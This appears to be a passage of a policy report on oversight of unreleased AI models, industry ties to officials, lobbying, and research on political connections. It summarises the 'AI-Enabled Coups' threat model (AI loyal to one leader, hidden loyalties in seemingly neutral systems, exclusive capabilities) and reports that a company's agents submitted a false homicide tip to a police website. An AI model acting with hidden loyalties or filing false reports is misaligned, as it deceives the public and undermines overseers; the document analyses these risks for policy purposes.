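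Keeping a model internal also has safety benefits. A criminal who can't get N-1 can't use it to attack a hospital, and Northfield can watch a few hundred employees more closely than millions of customers. A rule that required approval for every internal version would also be unworkable, because developers train so many. California's "extensively internally" is a better threshold because it would cover a version that writes much of the company's code but not one that two engineers try for an afternoon.

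Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected public bodies about their internal use of advanced systems. Such disclosure would have helped with Model 2, which outsiders learned about from a report that Anthropic chose to write. But it would also give governments secret knowledge of powerful models, and perhaps access to them.

### A government with a model that nobody else knows about

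*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, examines how access to unreleased models could help someone seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and their refusal can stop it. AI systems that could do this work would remove that protection.

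"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power using AI: AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside systems that appear neutral, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A small group with exclusive access might be better at hacking, planning and designing weapons than everyone else, including the rest of its own government. The argument applies to company executives as well as heads of state.

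Exclusive access could do harm even without a coup. Suppose Northfield secretly gives N-1 to an intelligence agency, which uses the model to find a flaw in a telephone network and then exploits the flaw to listen to journalists. The telephone company wouldn't know there was a flaw to fix, and legislators who have never heard of N-1 are unlikely to ask about it. If the agency runs N-1 on its own network, Northfield may know no more about how the agency uses it than Anthropic did about the Pentagon's prompts.

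There are good objections to the coup scenario. No publicly known model comes close to replacing an army or a civil service. Governments have also kept codebreaking and other capabilities secret for decades, and in democracies courts and legislative committees supervise some of this work. An exclusive advantage may not last, since Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Davidson and colleagues would reply that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research. That is possible, but the acceleration would have to be much larger than Model 2's results show.

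On the public evidence from 2026, unexamined company models are a more pressing problem than secret and exclusive government use. Model 2's developer did not test it fully, and no public body is known to have examined it. Such government use could do more damage, but there is no documented case of it with an internal-only model.

Giving officials access reduces the first danger and increases the second, so it matters which officials get it and what they may do with the model. The National Security Agency, for example, could itself use N-1 for spying. A civilian testing body could examine the model on Northfield's premises for a few weeks without taking a copy, and tell a legislative committee that N-1 exists. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing strong capabilities among several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. None of this can start until someone outside Northfield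 knows about N-1, so a reporting duty based on internal use, like California's, is more useful here than any deadline based on release.

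## Hiring, money and personal contact between officials and AI companies

In most of the 2026 cases, officials learned about an unreleased model because someone at the company told them, often on a call or in a private meeting, so it matters who can get such a meeting, who used to work for whom, and who has money at stake. Dozens of former officials now work for Anthropic and OpenAI, investors in AI companies have advised the president, and the companies and their executives have given tens of millions of dollars to political groups. Despite these ties, Anthropic and OpenAI had plenty of trouble with the government.

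### How a tie can affect policy

Ties to officials can help a company in several ways, and a rule that blocks one may not block the others. The simplest is access to decision-makers. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and slower AI development, and Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". Three days later Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, discussed AI safety with Emil Michael and Howard Lutnick, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*. Few companies could have arranged such a meeting so soon after angering the president.

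Officials may also depend on expertise that only the company has. When the June export directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to help settle the dispute, according to an Axios report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic staff to meet White House officials next week, Axios reports*. Reuters could not verify the report. The people who best understood the safeguards worked for the company that wanted its models back on sale. The government's own testers could check some of the staff's claims, which is a good reason to pay for such testers.

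An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, even if nobody mentions the job. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and she joined Anthropic the next year. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company while in office. But an official who wants a similar career would know that only a few companies hire people with her skills.

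An official's investments can create a conflict of interest even if the official has no contact with a company. David Sacks kept some of his technology investments while advising Trump on AI, and the White House gave him waivers to do so.

Donations can buy a company goodwill or just a chance to be heard. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association on 6 May, according to Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). At the time, state attorneys general from both parties were taking action against AI companies over harm to users, including children. There is no evidence that the gift changed any attorney general's mind.

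Officials have influence over Anthropic because it fears losing their favour. Before Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, Amodei's opponents sent the White House a brief accusing him of "deep Democratic ties" and a long record of attacking Trump. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, could not establish who wrote it. When a chief executive's political loyalties are under scrutiny, his company has a reason to flatter the president, whatever it thinks of his policies. Earlier in September, Brown had appeared beside Lutnick at a G20 technology summit and praised Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick told Bloomberg that Anthropic had "gotten religion".

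### Former officials at the companies

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks movement between government and business, has identified more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who went to work in the AI industry. In August it counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at the data company Palantir. The group wants the next Democratic president to keep such people out of senior posts, and it decided for itself who counted as senior. But it names many of the officials and their jobs, so readers can check those cases.

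Several former officials who joined AI companies have jobs that involve selling to the government or dealing with its security agencies. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra from Biden's National Security Council.

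These people probably have little personal influence with Trump's appointees, but they know how agencies buy software, grant clearances and write rules, which is useful under any president. They would also be valuable if Democrats regained power. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress.

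Anthropic has sought contacts among Republicans as well. In February it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. Liddell's connections did not prevent Trump from banning the company's products from federal agencies later that month. Anthropic has also paid Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump.

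Harrison Fields was a deputy White House press secretary from January to August 2025. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported in April 2026 that he was a consultant to Anthropic. Fields replied that he was not on its staff and did not lobby for it. The article first says Anthropic had used him since 2025, but later reports that Anthropic confirmed working with him since 2024. The difference matters because the earlier date would mean the relationship began before he took the White House job. The article does not report that Anthropic paid him while he was in government, and the 2024 date may be a mistake.

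Anthropic's most senior policy appointment of the year was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and aide to President Obama, who became its first chief global affairs officer. According to *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, his task includes finding common ground with the Trump administration. Before joining Anthropic's management, he spent part of the year on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission. He had also co-led a study that informed California's SB 53, one of the few laws that cover internal-only models. This experience may have made him the best-qualified candidate.

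In September, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation recruited Paul Christiano as a director. He had been head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, under Kelly, and had worked at OpenAI before that. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that companies hire such people to influence regulation. Christiano's technical knowledge may help the foundation supervise the company better. But he and Kelly, two of the institute's leading figures, had now gone to the two companies whose models it first arranged to test.

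### What the cooling-off rules allow

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 207, restricts what officials can do after they leave. It does not stop them from taking a job with a company they dealt with. Its main limits are on contacting the government on the new employer's behalf:

- Former officials may never contact the government about a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially and that involved particular parties.
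- For two years, they may not do so about such matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year.
- For one year, senior officials may not try to influence their former department on almost anything. For the most senior, including Cabinet members, the period is two years and covers more officials.

Suppose a senior Commerce official negotiates a testing agreement with Northfield, the imaginary developer of the model N-1, and then joins the company. She can never argue with the government over that agreement on Northfield's behalf, and for a year she can't ask Commerce for anything else either. But from her first day she can generally tell her new colleagues how the department's testers think, which arguments work on them and whom to call. She can also draft letters for someone else to sign.

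The permanent ban also does not cover general policy. If the same official had helped to write the unpublished review framework, which is not specific to any company, she could represent Northfield in discussions about it once her year was up.

Biden's appointees had signed a stricter pledge, which extended the one-year limit to two years and restricted some behind-the-scenes help. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order that created the pledge. Under the statute alone, most senior officials who left that day could lobby their old departments from January 2026, just before the year's disputes over Claude, Mythos and GPT-5.6 began.

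### Investors in the White House

Sacks came to the White House from Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI policy, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI. The automated news summary *Hard News Tracker* (2026) dates Krishnan's departure to the end of June. Andreessen Horowitz still has a tie to Trump through its head, who advises him on science and technology, according to the Los Angeles Times.

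A different statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for serving officials to take part in a specific matter that could affect their own finances. An official with a conflicting investment can sell it, stay out of the decision or get a waiver. One kind of waiver requires the person who appointed the official to find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the official's work. A separate ethics rule normally makes new officials stay out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, even if they have no investment in it, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

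Sacks was a special government employee, a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year, so he could keep his job at Craft. The conflict-of-interest law still applied to him. The White House gave him a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI later that year. It reasoned that he had sold, or was selling, most of the relevant assets, and that the rest were too small to matter.

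In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with some tie to AI. The count may overstate the conflict, because many of the companies were ordinary software businesses that advertised AI features. It also doesn't measure the value of the stakes. Sacks said he had followed the rules and had given up valuable investments to serve.

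The waiver process is a weak safeguard for someone in Sacks's position. The White House decided whether its own adviser's interests were small, and the public could not see exactly what he had sold or when. A waiver also does not address an adviser's general outlook. In May, Sacks warned Trump that a voluntary review of new models might become compulsory, a warning that suited AI investors in general. But he had long argued publicly against AI regulation, and he might have given the same advice if he had owned nothing.

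Requiring officials to sell all their holdings in AI companies before they start, and publishing the dates, would be better than excluding everyone with experience in the industry. Someone who has never worked with AI companies may believe whatever the companies tell him.

### Lobbying and political donations

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which the government watchdog POGO based on filings made in October. POGO counts about $37 million in lobbying by the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

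In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. The group also lists $1.54 million and $660,000 in payments to outside firms. A company's own filing normally includes what it pays outside lobbyists, so adding these payments to the totals would probably count some money twice.

The Daily Beast says Anthropic's lobbying spending grew 511% under Trump's second term, to $1.1 million a quarter by the end of 2025. But it measures that growth from $180,000 in early 2024, when Biden was still president. Anthropic was much smaller then, and some of the increase would have happened under any president.

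Lobbying filings list the issues a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each. Nvidia, for example, has a lot at stake in the rules on selling chips to China, which have little to do with who can use an unreleased model. POGO also cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. A company might lobby on many of these bills without mentioning early access.

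Some political donations are much larger. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. The table combines Federal Election Commission records, public announcements and the Revolving Door Project's report.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (announced) | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
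| Second half of 2025 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump | $25 million |
| 12 February 2026 (announced) | Anthropic | Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards | $20 million |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic | Republican Attorneys General Association | $250,000 |

The Brockmans' gift alone was more than three times what the three companies spent on lobbying in the third quarter. Brockman also helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates from both parties who are friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic's employees have their own committee, AnthroPAC, which the company registered on 3 April and which can give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election.

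Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But Anthropic's largest gift in the table went to a group that wants more rules. Anthropic might benefit from those rules if they cost its smaller competitors more. Even so, it is hard to say the industry is buying a single policy when $20 million went to one side and $25 million went to support a president on the other.

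### The White House Accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and several others attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models, so Nadella's decision not to sign doesn't necessarily mean the company objects to outside checks.

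The accord is 308 words long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
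2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

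If Northfield signed the accord, the first layer would apply to N-1 even though the company never plans to release it, because the accord covers training. This is an advantage over the June executive order, which ties government access to a release date. But if Northfield's auditor found that N-1 had broken into a supplier's network, the auditor would report it to the board committee, which would make sure that someone fixed the problem. The four layers don't require Northfield to tell the supplier, the government or the public.

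Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no deadline or penalty, and no official is responsible for checking whether companies keep their promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Northfield could choose its own auditor, decide what the auditor sees and hire a different one next year. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor compliance.

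The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce parts of the accord indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If Northfield told customers that an independent auditor had checked N-1's controls when nobody had, the FTC could treat that as deception. Most of the accord is vague, which makes it harder to enforce this way.

### The incidents Anthropic reported afterwards

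Amodei met Trump at least twice in three days, at the dinner on 27 September and the signing on the 29th. Officials later complained that he had not disclosed incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic told US officials about the incidents on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. One official said, "They were hiding the ball" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

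In one incident disclosed that Friday, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification was "not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation".

Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after it finished reviewing the incidents. It is also working with the Super Intelligence Force on a process for reporting them.

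Whether that is a good answer depends on what Amodei knew on 29 September, which neither the complaint nor the reply establishes. If Anthropic had already confirmed the incidents, its chief executive signed a promise to stop models from hacking without mentioning cases that involved government sites. If the review had barely begun, a warning at lunch might have been wrong or incomplete. Even then, he could have said that the company was investigating something, with little risk beyond an awkward moment.

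The officials' complaint also has a weakness, because the White House had not written down the obligation it described. The accord that Trump signed that day contains no duty to notify anyone, and AI companies say the administration's process for reporting incidents isn't straightforward. A rule requiring a first notice within, say, 72 hours would have made the dispute much easier to judge. New York will have such a rule for serious incidents from January.

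### Access without favour

The day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible deception and harm to consumers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, before the White House lunch, and it continued after the lunch. POGO reports that the agency has sent civil subpoenas, which are legal demands for information.

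Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules while also seeking exemptions from competition law that would let them agree on limits to AI development. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could also protect them from new rivals. But companies that really wanted to slow down together would need such an exemption, so the request doesn't prove bad faith.

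In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), former FTC chair Lina Khan said people should take the inquiry with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has made clear that Trump decides what the agency does. If she is right, the inquiry is poor evidence of independent enforcement. It could give companies another reason to stay on good terms with the president, who could end it or make it worse for them. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes keeping America ahead in AI.

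The FTC had been fairly lenient with the industry as a whole before this. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the decision to Trump's AI Action Plan. The plan told the agency to review past orders in general, so Rytr did not need personal connections to benefit.

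Irritation with AI executives was common in both parties by October. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Senator Bernie Moreno, another Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic, which had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, had proposed a bill that would do so and then retreated from parts of it.

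Critics of Trump on the left and the right nevertheless blame his closeness to the industry for the government's limited response to the summer's AI hacking incidents, according to The Jerusalem Post. The ties may well have contributed, but Trump also believes that regulation would help China. In September he rejected new rules just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. Ferguson doubts that the executives were sincere, however, so the rejection may have been what they wanted.

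### France and Britain

The best-known European case is an earlier one, that of Cédric O, who was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, he became an adviser and shareholder at Mistral, a new French AI company. He argued publicly against strict rules for general-purpose models and also sat on a committee that advised the French government on AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of these models.

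O had a direct financial interest in that position, and his former colleagues were negotiating it. French law requires former ministers to submit private jobs to a transparency authority for three years. The authority can restrict their contacts with former colleagues, but it can't easily stop them from giving interviews. France also had its own reason to protect one of Europe's few serious AI companies, and Germany and Italy took the same side without having a former minister at Mistral. The final Act kept binding duties for powerful models but exempted open-source ones from some of the lighter requirements. Mistral then published many of its models openly, so it benefited from the exemption, though it gained much less than the three governments had proposed.

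Several senior British politicians have made similar moves. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, worked for Meta from 2018 to early 2025. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its programme of partnerships with governments. Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, and said he would give the money to charity.

Sunak's case is the most closely related to model access. As prime minister he hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up what became the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies such as Anthropic for access to new models. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government until July 2026, two years after he left office. It could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it that same October and gave its work to other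 bodies. There is no evidence that Sunak helped Anthropic with the institute. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute less than a year after his appointment, so the appointment did not guarantee Britain access.

### Public records of meetings

British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. American law has no equivalent for executive officials in general and relies mainly on reports from lobbyists.

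| | UK ministers' lists | US lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The government department | The company or its lobbying firm |
| Names the official | Yes | No, only the agency or chamber of Congress |
| Date of the meeting | Yes, at least the month | No, only the quarter |
| Subject | A short phrase | General issues and bill numbers |
| Money spent | No | Yes |

The American reports also miss a lot of chief executives' contact with officials. A person generally counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Amodei could have dinner with the president and Altman could call a Cabinet secretary without either having to register.

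Presidents Obama and Biden chose to publish many White House visitor records, but Trump stopped doing so in his first term. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not give the public a right to records of visits to the president's own office. Anthropic's meeting with Susie Wiles is therefore on record only because journalists asked and both sides confirmed it, whereas anyone can look up how much the company spent on lobbying in the spring of 2026.

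The British system would have worked somewhat better for Andy Jassy's conversation with Scott Bessent on 11 June, a day before the export directive. If a British minister had held that conversation as a formal call, the department should have listed it, and anyone could have seen that Amazon had spoken to the minister just before the government acted against another company's product. But the entry might have appeared months later and said only "to discuss artificial intelligence". It would not have mentioned a jailbreak. An informal text message might not have been listed at all.

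## What studies of political connections have measured

A public list of meetings can show that an official spoke to a company, but not whether the conversation changed a decision. Economists have studied the effect of such contacts mainly through share prices and lobbyists' fees, and have good evidence that connections are worth money to the firms and people who have them. It is much less clear whether the public loses as a result. Research on AI companies has so far relied mostly on interviews and collected examples.

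### Isolating the tie

When a company that employs former officials wins a government contract, the former officials may have won it, or the company may simply be good at its work. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman 2001) points out that the business sense that makes a firm profitable may also help it make political friends. A firm's profits can therefore overstate the value of its connections, but they can also understate it, because the firm may spend what it gains from its connections on keeping them.

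Researchers get around this by studying events that change the tie but not the firm. A politician's sudden death is the clearest example. Fisman cites a 1990 study by Brian Roberts of the unexpected death of Senator Henry Jackson. Shares in companies tied to Jackson fell, while shares in companies tied to his successor on the Armed Services Committee rose. Faccio and Parsley (2007), in *Sudden Deaths*, extended this approach to politicians' deaths around the world since 1973. They treated every company headquartered in the politician's home town as connected, which is crude but easy to check.

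These are event studies. The researcher first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then subtracts that from what the share actually did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share price responds to the market, and α is its usual daily change when the market is flat. Suppose Northfield, the imaginary AI developer, had publicly traded shares with an α of 0.1% and a β of 1.5. The president names one of its directors commerce secretary on a day when the market rises 2%. The formula predicts a rise of 3.1%. If Northfield's shares rise 7.1%, the abnormal return is 4 percentage points. The next day the market falls 1%, so the formula predicts a fall of 1.4%, but the shares fall 2.4%, an abnormal return of −1 point. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is 3 points, or about $1.5 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

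That would be investors' estimate of what the appointment was worth to Northfield, and investors can be wrong. They might also expect the new secretary to help every AI company, so a good study compares connected firms with similar unconnected ones. Milyo (2012), in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, accepts that some firms' value depends heavily on which party is in power, but argues that people overinterpret event studies. An oil company may gain from an election because of the winner's energy policy, even if it has no ties to the new government.

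### Share prices in Jakarta and New York

Indonesia under President Suharto suited this method because power was so centralised. Fisman used ratings from consultants in Jakarta, who had scored the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 on how much they depended on political connections. The groups of Suharto's children scored 5. Rumours about Suharto's health hit the stock market six times between 1995 and 1997. Each time, the more dependent of the 79 firms in the sample lost more value on average.

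The rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so Fisman had to estimate the effect of a real departure. For every 1% that the market fell on such news, a firm's shares fell about another 0.28% for each extra point on the scale of dependence. The most common guess among the investment bankers he asked was that the market would fall 20% if Suharto died suddenly. On that assumption, shares in the most dependent firms would have fallen about 23 percentage points more than shares in the least dependent. Fisman warned that this calculation went far beyond his data.

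Fisman also checked whether connected firms were more sensitive to bad news in general. Connected firms did no worse than others just after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or after sharp falls in the American market. This makes the tie to Suharto a convincing explanation. But the consultants' ratings were subjective, and Fisman found no systematic pattern when Suharto fell in 1998, amid riots and a currency collapse.

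Researchers have usually found much smaller effects in the United States. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports an exception. On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and his official diary was public. The researchers counted a financial firm as connected if its executives had met him or shared a board with him. They also used a New York headquarters as a third, cruder measure.

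Connected firms had an abnormal return, relative to other financial firms, of about 6% after the first full trading day and 12% after ten. Their abnormal returns turned negative in January, when Geithner's tax problems threatened his confirmation. This reversal is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because a general recovery in bank shares would not have depended on his tax problems.

However, the government rescued Citigroup, the bank with the most ties to Geithner, on the weekend between the leak and the announcement. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore dropped Citigroup and the firms whose shares moved most closely with it. The effect remained, but the sample of more than 500 firms then had only 15 connected firms by the diary measure and nine by the personal-ties measure.

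"The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times" found no gains for firms connected to four other recent Treasury secretaries similar to those for firms connected to Timothy Geithner. Goldman Sachs' shares fell when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, got the job in 2006. The paper also cites a study that estimated the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney at zero.

They explain the difference by the unusual discretion Geithner would have. In late 2008 the Treasury was deciding which institutions got cheap capital from a $700 billion programme, using criteria that few outsiders understood. An official who has to act quickly calls people he knows and hires people he trusts, so their firms can benefit even if he is honest. Officials had similar discretion in 2026, when they decided without published criteria which customers could use Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. The comparison suggests that personal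 contacts would have mattered more than usual then, though it relies heavily on one appointment in an exceptional crisis.

### Contacts and expertise

Former officials may be valuable to a company because of whom they know or what they know about government. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by studying congressional aides who had become lobbyists. When a senator left office, the senator's former aides lost a contact in power but knew as much about government as before, and their lobbying revenue fell by 24% on average.

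In a 2011 draft of the paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared these lobbyists with others whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, had stayed in office. Revenue fell within six months and was still about 20% lower after three years. The fall was largest when the senator had sat on the powerful Finance or Appropriations committees. For lobbyists who had worked for House members, the overall effect was small and could have been due to chance.

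The draft puts the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* describes a similar figure as lost earnings, but the researchers measured what clients paid and could not tell how much of it reached the lobbyist. Their sample included only 88 lobbyists whose senators left, and they had no direct evidence that clients got better laws for their money.

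More than 100 Biden officials joined the AI industry. Given this finding, many of their contacts had probably lost much of their value, since most of their colleagues in senior posts left office in January 2025. Companies were more likely paying for their knowledge of government, or hiring them in anticipation of a future Democratic administration. A former Trump official's contacts may still be valuable, because the usual one-year limit on lobbying an old department can end while his former colleagues are still there.

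In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and measured expertise by how narrow a range of issues the lobbyist worked on. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on defence too. A lobbyist who sold only health care expertise would have had little reason to switch.

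Clients also paid 8–10% more for work by a team of lobbyists that included someone with a relevant connection, but only 3–5% more if it included a relevant specialist. When the researchers estimated what each lobbyist added, only connections still earned a premium. Specialists' fees also didn't rise when their issue became busy, because other lobbyists started working on it.

Expertise still mattered to politicians. They mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but about 26% of the specialists connected to them came from the other party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. This suggests that politicians deal with lobbyists partly to learn from them, not only to trade favours with friends.

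### Studies of AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the main study of influence in AI policy. They asked how the industry might bring about regulatory capture, defined as industry using regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals. The table shows the channels they named most often.

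| Channel | Roughly what it covers | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which issues officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct argument | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Control over what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

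The counts show how many experts thought of each channel, but not how well it works. An expert may see a company lobby against a rule that is later weakened, but she cannot see what officials would have done if the company had not lobbied. Seventeen experts may also be thinking of the same few well-known cases. Economists have most carefully measured the hiring of former officials, which is not among the six channels these experts mentioned most often.

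Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, catalogued 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most frequent categories were attempts to shape how people talk about AI, and violations or contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Companies and officials often justified such conduct by saying that regulation stifles innovation, or by appealing to the national interest. The catalogue helps readers recognise these arguments, but it can't establish how much policy the companies changed, and some of the conduct it includes, such as breaking copyright law, does not necessarily mean that a company has captured a regulator.

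To prove capture as Wei and colleagues define it, a researcher would have to show that a company changed a policy and that the public was worse off as a result. Neither a jump in share prices nor a lobbyist's fee shows that. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists how much lobbying harms the public overall among the main open questions. For example, industry objections very likely helped to cut the review window in Executive Order 14409 from 90 days to 30, but nobody knows whether a longer review would have caught more dangerous models or merely delayed useful ones.

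### Applying the methods to AI companies

An event study of the 2026 cases would be hard to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares for most of the period, and there are too few developers to form a decent comparison group. Shares in large listed companies are a poor substitute because many other things affect their price. Amazon, for instance, both reported the Fable 5 jailbreak and had a large stake in Anthropic, so a change in its share price after the export directive would be difficult to interpret.

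The events also overlap. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a former Trump aide, to its board in February, the same month Trump banned its products. Even if Anthropic had had a share price, it would have been hard to separate the value of Liddell's contacts from the damage done by the ban. Collin Burns's four days as head of the government's testing centre would have been easier to study, but he lost the job because of his tie to Anthropic. The studies mostly look for benefits from a connection, but in 2026 a connection to a company the government opposed could be a handicap.

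The lobbying studies are easier to apply, because AI companies file the same public reports as everyone else. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones when Republicans held power. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, so researchers could see whether AI companies move money to lobbyists with Democratic ties. The reports would still leave out most of the chief executives' direct contact with officials.

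The finding that contacts are scarcer than expertise may not hold for unreleased models. A lobbyist who needs to understand a health bill can consult a university professor, but only Anthropic's staff can explain in detail how Model 2 behaves inside the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. A company with a withheld model may therefore not need former officials to get policymakers' attention.

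### The case for close contact

Officials who never spoke to AI companies would make worse decisions. Officials learned of Mythos Preview's hacking ability before the public did because Anthropic briefed them, which gave them time to protect government systems. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that clients may pay for connected lobbyists because politicians trust those lobbyists, which would make it easier to pass on accurate information.

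An official can also learn a lot from biased advisers if their biases differ. Suppose Northfield tells officials that a safety review needs only 10 days, and a hospital association that fears cyberattacks says it needs 60. Each knows the other can expose an exaggeration, so each has a reason to stay closer to the truth. Bertrand and colleagues use this theory to explain why politicians listen to specialists from the other party.

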